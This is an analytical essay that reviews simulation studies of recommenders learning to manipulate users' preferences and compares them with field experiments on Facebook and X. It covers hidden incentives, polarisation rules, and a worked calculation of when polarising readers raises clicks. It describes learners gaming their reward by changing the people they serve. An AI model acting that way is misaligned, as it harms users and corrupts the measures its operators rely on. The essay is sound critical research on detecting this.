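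Research on the *mere exposure* effect, people's tendency to like what they see often, would have supported the rule better because it measures liking. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this research and describes an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of made-up products in different proportions. Each additional exposure raised the attractiveness of those proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

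An effect of 0.2 points per exposure can't continue for long, because 30 exposures would take someone from the bottom of the scale to the top. The news service's rule is milder, since a typical recommendation raises the chance of a matching click by only 0.03 percentage points. The experiments therefore give little reason to think the individual steps are too large, but they don't support the assumption that hundreds of steps add up across a whole category without any of the effect wearing off.

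### Backlash against the other side

Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule that articles from the opposing side make readers more partisan has a more direct source. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) offered American Twitter users money to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but not significantly so in statistical terms.

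The simulation applies the same rule to both sides, but this experiment clearly supports it for only one. Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy, whereas the rule changes the probability of a click. The simulation also assumes that more partisan readers click more, an assumption that Sparr's simulation left out.

Later evidence on backlash is mixed. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* concludes that social media use is mostly associated with higher polarisation, and it counts the Twitter experiment as part of the causal evidence. But it also describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the opposing side reduced affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other party. This experiment may be the closer match to the simulations, because its opposing views came from news outlets and the simulated readers see news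 articles.

Another study, *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects*, found that extreme content from opponents rarely caused a backlash. This is the content one would most expect to cause one, so the finding counts against a rule that produces a backlash every time. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines*, a review, argues that contact between opponents moderates people's views offline but apparently not online. However, contact that fails to moderate people's views doesn't necessarily make them more extreme.

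Flaxman and Goel studied 50,000 American internet users and found that using social media and search engines was associated with both more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users. Krueger and colleagues cite this study and suggest that exposure to opposing views might therefore be counterproductive. That is possible, but exposure and distance could also rise together for unrelated reasons.

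The simulated backlash is also much faster than anything in these experiments. With the average polarisation factor of 1.055 from the earlier version of the study, eight right-wing articles raise the strong left reader's probability of clicking on a left-wing article from 40 to 61 per cent, and a dozen raise it to the 75 per cent limit, all within one session of 30 recommendations. Bail and colleagues found their change in survey answers after a month of messages, and it was clear in only one party.

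### Preferences that people choose

Carroll and colleagues' simulated users choose their next preferences partly by how well these would suit the feed they expect. The idea comes from Bernheim and colleagues, who offer a mathematical theory, not an experiment. They argue that the theory could explain various known phenomena. This gives it some support, but other theories may explain the same phenomena, and explaining them doesn't show what numbers to use in the simulation. In the theory, mindset flexibility is a trait, which presumably varies from person to person, but Carroll and colleagues gave all their users the same value without measuring it in anyone.

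Curmei and colleagues propose a stricter way to build such users. The modeller starts with an effect that psychologists have documented, writes it as an equation, simulates it with different recommenders and compares the predictions with data. They illustrate the method with three effects and a user who dislikes sport but keeps seeing it:

- **Mere exposure** predicts that the user will gradually come to like sport.
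- **Operant conditioning**, in which people do more of what has rewarded them, predicts that the user will like sport more if it turns out better than expected and less if it turns out worse.
- **Hedonic adaptation**, in which changes in happiness fade, predicts that the user will return to their usual attitude to sport, whatever the recommender shows.

Their equation for mere exposure works like the influence rule in RecSim NG, except that the item's quality has no effect. Each item moves the user a fixed fraction of the remaining distance toward it, so the steps get smaller as the user approaches the item and can't carry the user past the end of the scale.

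The evidence for hedonic adaptation counts against any rule in which exposure always increases liking. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between 10 seconds and one minute into it. In another, three 15-second viewings of a painting reduced people's happiness with it by about 12 points. Students who had chosen a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later. These are short exposures to single items, so the declines may reflect boredom with a particular song rather than with a kind of music. But these experiments resemble using a recommender about as closely as the mere-exposure experiments do, and in them exposure reduced liking.

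None of the three founding simulations gives users a personal baseline that they return to. This matters because a recommender gains less from a change that fades than from one that lasts.

Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their equations fit real data, and they say the models would need testing before anyone used them for a real system. They also say it is a stretch to apply operant conditioning, a theory of behaviour, to preferences. They suggest rejecting models that make implausible predictions, such as that people will end up consuming almost only one type of content. That test is sensible for recommenders like those already in use. It is less helpful for judging Carroll and colleagues' result, in which a long-horizon recommender moves users into one small region of taste, because data from other kinds of recommender can't show what that one would do.

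### Changing the feed on real platforms

Field experiments avoid the differences between a laboratory and a real feed because participants use a platform as they normally would. In one of a set of experiments that researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 American presidential election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

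Another experiment from the same election, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced 23,377 users' exposure to posts from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility between parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

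This is a fairly direct test of backlash. If a dozen opposing articles could nearly double a person's appetite for their own side's news, seeing more opposing content throughout an election campaign should have changed people's attitudes at least detectably. Political news was only a small fraction of what users saw, so the increase in opposing content may have been modest, but the simulated rule needs very little. An average effect as large as the simulated one looks very unlikely among ordinary Facebook users.

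Gauthier and colleagues also note that studies of YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles. Their own experiment, on X in the summer of 2023, had a different result. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand and others the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. The table gives the changes in standard deviations, with positive numbers for more engagement, more conservative or pro-Kremlin views, or more polarisation:

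| Measure | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Apart from the last row, every effect of switching the algorithm on was statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off was. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person with the algorithm would be more conservative about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the algorithm had no effect.

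The algorithm promoted conservative posts, which made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see after switching the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps to explain why switching it off had no effect. The explanation isn't certain, since people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

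The simulated users would probably show a similar asymmetry. In Carroll and colleagues' formula, a stubborn user moved to 270° by a recommender would value staying there at 0.86 and returning to 80° at −0.35, even when shown a balanced mix of content. Switching off the recommender would not bring that user back. The mechanisms differ, however, because the simulated user's preferences have changed, while a person on X may partly just be following different accounts.

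The experiment is also relevant to the news service's loyalty rule, under which readers visit more often if the top article interests them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82.1 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8 per cent of those who didn't switch. This is the clearest match between people and any of the influence rules, but also the least surprising, since the algorithm favours posts that engage people and X would be unlikely to keep a feed that drove users away.

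The simulated users' backlash is a poor match for how people responded. The algorithm increased the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. If opposing content polarised them, they should have moved to the left, but their views hardly changed. The shift came from Republicans and independents, who seem to have moved towards content they were already inclined to accept. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare these groups reliably.

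### What small effects over a few weeks leave open

These experiments are good evidence against fast and powerful influence on the average user, but much weaker evidence about what a recommender could do if it learned to change people over years.

One reason is that most of these experiments remove something people have already had for a long time. A null result from switching off an algorithm could mean that it had no effects or that its effects don't disappear within weeks. Leaving the platform seems to do more than switching off its algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the researchers' own threshold for significance.

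The experiments also compare people who live in the same society. If an algorithm rewards angrier posts, politicians will write them, and users with a chronological feed will see them too. Comparing the two groups of users can't detect a change that reaches both.

The algorithms in these experiments promoted engaging content, but nobody has shown that they had learned to change people's opinions to increase later engagement. Their effects may therefore be by-products, like those of Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender. The ordinary X algorithm left affective polarisation unchanged. But Gauthier and colleagues report that it did change when other researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in X users' feeds. Evidently a ranking that singles out the relevant posts can change how people feel, and experiments with algorithms that don't select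 such posts can't show how large that change could be.

An effect can be too small for an experiment to detect and still be worth exploiting. For Kasirzadeh and Evans's strong left reader, a right-wing article had to have an effect of about 2.6 per cent to break even in a session of 30 articles. In a session of 1,000, an increase of 0.075 per cent is enough, if it lasts and the recommender gives later clicks full weight.

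If a real person responded this weakly and saw one such article every day for seven weeks, their probability of clicking on a left-wing article would rise from 40 to 41.5 per cent. Researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference from one yes-or-no answer per person. In the X experiment, the two groups that started on the chronological feed had about 600 people each. A large platform has enough users to find such an effect in principle, though a learner would have to separate it from everything else that affects clicks.

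This calculation assumes the change is permanent. If half of it wore off every 100 articles, the reader would have to respond about seven times as strongly before the gain from showing the first right-wing article made up for the loss. How long a change lasts therefore matters as much as how large it is, but these experiments give little information about duration. The longest gap between exposure and test in the headline experiments above was about two weeks, and Gauthier and colleagues surveyed their participants while they were still on their assigned feeds.

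## Which design choices the results depend on, and how they can be disputed

The researchers had to decide how long a change in a user's preferences lasts, along with several other things, and together these decisions largely determine whether a recommender can gain by changing its users. The table compares Krueger and colleagues' news service, Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisan readers, and Carroll and colleagues' users, whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle.

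| | News service | Partisan readers | Tastes on a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence rule | The top article strengthens interest in its category, and loyalty follows interest | Opposing articles make readers click more on their own side | Users adopt tastes that suit the feed they expect |
| Why some users are worth more | Readers with one strong interest are easier to predict | Polarised readers click more | Users near 270° choose more consistently |
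| Horizon | The current click, with PBT every 10 steps | 30 articles, discount factor 0.999 | Discount factor 0.99 |
| Learner | Small network trained to predict clicks | Tabular Q-learning | PPO with a recurrent network |
| Comparison runs | No PBT; context swapping | Random policy; crude bandit | Myopic learner; even slates; penalised learners |
| Measure of change in users | Distance between old and new interests; change in the mix of readers | None | Plots of preferences; distance from safe shifts |
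| Main gaps in the printed parameters | Initial interests | Versions differ on the polarisation factor and the click limit | Randomness in how users pick new preferences |
| Link to code in the paper | No | Yes | No |

The "None" in the middle column is surprising, since the program holds every reader's click probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans plot what the recommender showed and how many clicks it collected, but not how much more polarised the readers became, so their evidence is about the recommender's strategy.

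### When changing a user pays

In all three simulations, a recommender has an incentive to change a user if

g × n > c

where c is the reward it gives up while causing the change, g is the extra reward per step afterwards, and n is the number of steps left. Both c and g are relative to the best the recommender could do while leaving the user alone.

The strong left reader meets this condition easily at a polarisation factor of 1.1, where showing the first right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks and later gains 1.16. On the circle, once the user is at 270°, the recommender recovers within three steps what it loses by showing a badly matched slate. In the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used as a unit test, cooperating gains twice as much on the next step as it loses on the current one.

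In the simulated news service, a recommender may give up nothing by changing a reader's interests. Its best guess about the reader's next click is the reader's favourite category, and putting that category on top also strengthens the reader's interest in it. If c, the amount given up, is zero, any later gain satisfies the condition. But n, the number of later steps that count, is also zero for a network trained only on the current click. Only the rankings in population-based training (PBT) can make those later steps count.

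The condition applies to much more than politics. In an early version of their study, Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a platform where posts about a certain singer get unusually high engagement, perhaps because her fans discuss her music in the comments. A recommender might show these posts to people with no interest in her, because some of them will become fans. Suppose a user clicks on 20 per cent of their usual posts but only 5 per cent of posts about the singer. Showing them ten posts about her instead of their usual ones would lose 1.5 clicks. If every user then became a fan who clicked on 30 per cent of such posts, the recommender would regain those clicks after showing each user 15 more. If only one user in five became a fan, it would have to show each fan 75 more, to make up for the clicks it lost on all five users.

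If the condition is met, an incentive is present in Krueger and colleagues' sense, but a learner may still not find the strategy. The researchers' choices also affected whether learners found it.

### What the researchers varied and what they fixed

**Strength and duration of influence.** Krueger and colleagues tried different rates of change for loyalty and interests, and their result held only when loyalty changed faster than interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their trained recommender on readers with other starting probabilities, but these readers followed the same influence rule. Carroll and colleagues report results for only one level each of stubbornness and availability bias (users predict the next slate by cubing the shares in the current one). Anyone with the program could remove the bias by changing the exponent from 3 to 1.

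None of the three made the effect of a recommendation fade over time. If a change loses half its remaining effect every ten steps, its total effect equals at most about 15 steps at full strength, however long the user stays. For the strong left reader, showing a single opposing article at a factor of 1.1 would gain at least as much as it lost only if the effect took about five articles or more to halve. At the average factor of 1.055, the effect would have to take about 11 articles to halve.

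The long-horizon recommender moves users to 270° on the circle because their choices are more consistent there. If users were equally consistent everywhere, moving them there would earn it no extra reward. Carroll and colleagues did not train recommenders on users whose consistency varied less around the circle.

For the partisan readers, the corresponding choice is that exposure to the other side raises a reader's chance of clicking on articles from their own side. Exposure could equally well lower the chance of clicking on articles from the other side instead. That reader would also become more partisan, in that their reading would be more lopsided, but they would not click more. Showing them opposing articles would then only lose the recommender clicks. The experiment thus depends on the assumption that backlash adds clicks, and Kasirzadeh and Evans did not try the alternative.

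Krueger and colleagues varied the rewards in their prisoner's dilemma. In the main version, cooperating immediately lowers the reward by half a point. In two others, it either has no immediate effect on the reward or raises it. These two versions are baselines for distinguishing a real tendency to invest in the future from randomness or poor training. Their news service has no comparable versions.

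**A learner that can find the strategy.** Krueger and colleagues note that population-based training (PBT) gives unusual control over what the learners become, because it intervenes many times during a single training run and copies the learners' parameters, which hold what they have learned. Most methods of this kind only adjust settings such as the learning rate. An engineer who tuned the settings once, before training, might get a different result. In the unit tests, Krueger and colleagues varied the population size and the interval between rankings, and replaced PBT with another outer layer. For the news service, they report only PBT with 20 networks and an interval of ten.

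Early in a trial, population-based training (PBT) could hardly select a network for how it had changed its readers since the previous ranking. One recommendation typically makes a matching click only 0.03 percentage points more likely, whereas chance alone would make the networks' accuracies vary by about 9 percentage points if PBT ranked them by their last ten clicks. Any effect would have to come from changes that had built up over many intervals between rankings.

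Carroll and colleagues helped their learner by giving it running estimates of each user's preferences, and they did not report what it learned without those estimates. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not give their learner such estimates, but they chose a method that suits very small problems.

Q-learning was practical for the partisan readers because there were only three kinds of article. The recommender's table has nearly five million entries. It would have about 154 million with four kinds of article, and about 280 trillion with ten, the number in the news service. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a real recommender would have to describe articles by their characteristics and use deep reinforcement learning, because treating each article as a separate action would make the problem far too large. Such a recommender would also have to determine which of many articles had changed the user.

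The recommender on the circle chooses among only six slates. None of the three studies reports what happens to the main result as the range of content grows.

**The simulation does not penalise a recommender for annoying users.** In the news service, a reader arrives at every step. Loyalty only determines which of the ten types that reader will be, so if all ten types became equally disenchanted, nothing would change. A recommender can therefore drive away the unpredictable types without losing any visits. Even if visits fell, the score would not reflect it, because accuracy is a rate. Predicting 80 per cent of 2,000 clicks gives a better score than predicting 50 per cent of 10,000, though a business would probably prefer the 10,000 clicks.

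Users in the three simulations can't respond to a bad recommendation by closing the app. The partisan readers stay for all 30 articles, no matter how many they dislike, and users on the circle have to choose something from every slate.

### Readers who can quit

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is simple enough to work out what would happen if readers could leave. They did not test this variant, so the figures below are calculated from their rules rather than simulated. Suppose the strong left reader quits the session with probability q after each right-wing article, and never otherwise. The polarisation factor is 1.1, the maximum click probability is 0.75, and the recommender knows the reader's type.

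If the recommender shows k right-wing articles first and left-wing articles for the rest of the session, the expected number of clicks is

0.1 × (1 + s + s² + … + sᵏ⁻¹) + sᵏ × (30 − k) × min(0.75, 0.4 × 1.1ᵏ)

where s = 1 − q is the chance that the reader stays after a right-wing article. The first part counts clicks on right-wing articles, each of which the reader must still be there to see. The second part counts clicks on left-wing articles, which the recommender gets only if the reader has stayed through all k of the others.

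Showing only left-wing articles gives 12 clicks. With one right-wing article, the sum is

0.1 + s × 29 × 0.44 = 0.1 + 12.76s

This exceeds 12 only if s is above 0.933, so the article is worth showing only if the reader's chance of quitting is below 6.7 per cent. The limit is slightly lower for plans with more right-wing articles, so above 6.7 per cent the recommender's best plan is not to change the reader's opinions.

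| Chance of quitting after each right-wing article | Best number of right-wing articles | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 17.95 |
| 2% | 6 | 15.64 |
| 4% | 6 | 13.86 |
| 6% | 5 | 12.26 |
| 7% | 0 | 12.00 |

With the average factor of 1.055, the threshold falls to 2.8 per cent. It would be even lower for a recommender that had to work out who the reader was, like the one in the study.

This looks like a serious objection, since a modest tendency to quit removes the incentive entirely. But below the threshold, the risk of quitting doesn't protect readers much. At 4 per cent, the best plan drives away 22 per cent of strong left readers before the recommender starts showing them what they like. It still earns 15 per cent more clicks than leaving them alone, because those who remain click much more.

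A longer session raises the threshold, but only up to a limit. Each right-wing article multiplies later clicks by 1.1 and the chance that the reader is still there by s, so it can increase total clicks only if 1.1 × s is above 1. The chance that the reader leaves after such an article must therefore be below 9.1 per cent, however long the session is.

The threshold depends more on what happens after the session. Suppose readers come back for ten more sessions unless they quit, in which case they never return, and the recommender counts all those later clicks. If polarisation carries over from one session to the next, the threshold rises to about 8.9 per cent. If readers start each session with their original opinions, polarising them in the first session increases total clicks only below about 0.7 per cent, because the recommender would be risking 120 later clicks for a gain that lasts one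 session. The risk of losing annoyed readers is therefore a strong deterrent only when influence fades between sessions.

The objection also depends on why readers quit. If they leave because an article offends them politically, the calculation above applies. If they leave because they are bored, they might quit after any article they don't click on. Polarising readers would then help to keep them, since a polarised reader ignores fewer articles. With a 7 per cent chance of quitting after each ignored article, showing only left-wing articles would get 6.9 clicks, while starting with six right-wing ones would get 9.7. Starting with the right-wing articles would continue to get more clicks until the chance of quitting reached almost 20 per cent. Sparr's simulated users become less satisfied whenever they don't click, so they are more like the bored readers than the offended ones.

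A critic who objects that real users would leave is right that the simulation omits this. Whether the omission weakens the result depends on what makes people leave and how long the recommender's influence lasts.

### What each comparison isolates

The three studies' comparison runs test different things, although they all seem to test whether a recommender learned to change its users' preferences.

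Krueger and colleagues ran their experiment with and without population-based training (PBT), using the same random seeds. This tests whether PBT leads to more change in the simulated users, but it doesn't show whether any extra change comes from an incentive to change them or from the networks being more accurate under PBT.

Carroll and colleagues' comparison of long-horizon and myopic learners isolates the effect of valuing later reward, which is closer to the question of whether recommenders learn to change preferences. But valuing later reward may also affect a recommender's behavior for reasons unrelated to changing preferences. The recommender might show an unfamiliar kind of content today to learn whether the user likes it, then use the result tomorrow. A myopic recommender isn't rewarded for doing this, so the two would behave differently even if users never changed. In this experiment,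 the running estimates of users' preferences probably left little to learn, so the problem is likely to be small. It would be larger for Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose recommender has to learn what each reader is like.

Testing for exploitation as they define it would require a run with the influence rule turned off. That run would remove only the recommender's opportunity to change the simulated users, and keep its innocent reasons for looking ahead.

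The most informative design would combine the last two comparisons. Suppose an experimenter trained four recommenders and counted how many opposing articles each showed to a partisan reader in an average session, with these invented results:

| | Influence rule on | Influence rule off |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 8 | 4 |
| Myopic | 3 | 3 |

The long horizon adds five opposing articles when readers can change and one when they can't, presumably because that article helps the recommender identify the reader. The difference of four is the best estimate of tampering. Comparing only the long-horizon results in the top row would also give four here, but the bottom row would show whether a myopic recommender also behaved differently once readers could change, as Carroll and colleagues' might.

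Switching the rule off has its own drawback, because readers with fixed opinions are easier to learn about than readers whose opinions change. The definition requires only that recommendations have no effect on opinions, so opinions can still change for other reasons. An experimenter could therefore record how each reader's opinions changed in the main run and impose the same changes, at the same steps, on a matching reader in the control run, whatever the recommender there showed. Opinions in the two groups would then change in the same way, and only the recommender's influence over them would differ.

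### Whether a possibility needs a realistic model

Simulations this small are easy to criticise because a reader can hold the whole influence rule in mind, see what it leaves out and work out by hand what would happen if it were different, as in the quitting example. Nobody could do that with a simulation built from millions of user records or from a language model. But a study of this kind is hard to refute if it claims only that a learner can discover how to manipulate its users. One environment in which this happens is enough to establish that claim, even if a critic builds ten others in which it doesn't.

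Existence proofs are usually defended on the grounds that they don't need a realistic environment. This defence works best for Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, because their claim is about learning algorithms. Engineers might reasonably assume that a learner trained only on immediate reward will never sacrifice that reward to set up a better situation later. The prisoner's dilemma test shows that population-based training (PBT) can make this assumption false. The test doesn't need to resemble a news service, because the assumption was supposed to hold in every environment.

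The defence works less well when a study draws conclusions about recommenders in general. In the early version of their study, Kasirzadeh and Evans concluded that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is "necessarily either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable". This conclusion depends on a commercial premise as well as their causal argument. A platform could remove the incentive to change preferences by rewarding something other than engagement, but they think commercial reasons would always prevent this. It could also stop the recommender from planning ahead, but then it would have no reason to use reinforcement learning.

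In the quitting example, all of a platform's readers are on the strong left and quit with a probability of 10 per cent after each opposing article. The platform rewards clicks, plans ahead and can influence opinions, yet its recommender has nothing to gain by polarising anyone. This counterexample refutes the claim that tampering must be learnable on every such platform, though not the claim that tampering is possible. The argument then has to rest on evidence about how often real users bring the recommender more reward after their preferences change, so the realism of the simulated users matters a great deal.

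Carroll and colleagues write that nobody has yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice, and that they can't guarantee their results would carry over to real users. They also expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well as beliefs about the feed, so they already acknowledge the objection that people are more complicated than the simulated users.

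A stronger objection to the narrow claim is that it is too easy to establish. If a researcher writes a rule that rewards changing users, a competent learner should be expected to discover this in training. The table of quitting probabilities already shows whether the incentive exists, without any training. Training adds evidence about how much information a learner needs to act on the incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did so with six running totals and no information about who the reader was, which wasn't obvious in advance.

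The other way to dispute an existence proof is to show that the reported result didn't happen. The program may contain a mistake, the result may disappear when somebody retrains the learner, or the behaviour may have another cause. The standards for an ordinary experiment apply in full to these objections. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Simulation as Experiment* that researchers should judge simulation studies of recommenders by the standards of empirical research, and that varied approaches and poor transparency have made such studies difficult to interpret, generalise and replicate. Researchers who offer an existence proof can answer the complaint about generalising by claiming very little, but they still need to be transparent, because readers can't accept that something happened in a program unless they can find out what the program did.

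### Rerunning the experiments

The political simulation is the easiest to check. Kasirzadeh and Evans link to their implementation on GitHub, which they say includes a trained recommender. That recommender alone could be used to answer some of the open questions, such as how polarised readers were at the end of a session, or how often it misclassified the centrist as a partisan. Running the missing control would require training new recommenders.

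A critic should decide in advance which results would count against the study. For example, the claim of tampering would fail if turning on the influence rule during training did not increase the number of opposing articles recommenders showed partisan readers by more than the usual variation between training runs. If it did, but a better algorithm earned more clicks without showing more of these articles, the claim would still hold, but in a weaker form.

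Someone repeating Carroll and colleagues' experiment would have to write the program from the paper. The paper gives even the learning algorithm's batch size and the number of memory cells in the network, but it doesn't give how randomly users choose among new preferences, and it is unclear about the centres of the six slates. A sensible replication would try several values for each. The gaps don't matter if the long-horizon recommender drives users to 270° under all of these values, but if it does so under only a few, the result is more fragile than the paper suggests.

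Training the four recommenders in the combined design ten times each would take less than a day on a 2020 laptop, since training took less than half an hour per condition. Repeated training would also show how much one trained recommender differs from the next, which the original results don't measure. Carroll and colleagues report standard errors below 0.1 for their scores, but these describe the variation between 1,000 runs with the same trained recommender.

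The news service is the hardest to check, because the rules printed in the paper don't fit the accuracies it reports. A failed replication would prove little, since the original program may have contained something the paper leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues' version shows that other researchers can run the design, but it doesn't verify the original numbers because they describe a different rule for clicks.

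Krueger and colleagues suggest also using their environments to compare learning algorithms and find which features make them prone to pursue hidden incentives. They think the news service supports this use, because PBT failed the unit tests and then also increased the drift in readers' interests. But the unit tests did not predict that their own remedy, context swapping, would fail in the news service. When a new algorithm fails the unit tests, the failure is therefore worth taking seriously, because it shows that the algorithm can sacrifice present reward for later gains. A pass is weaker evidence, because the next environment may differ from the tests in a way nobody has thought to vary.
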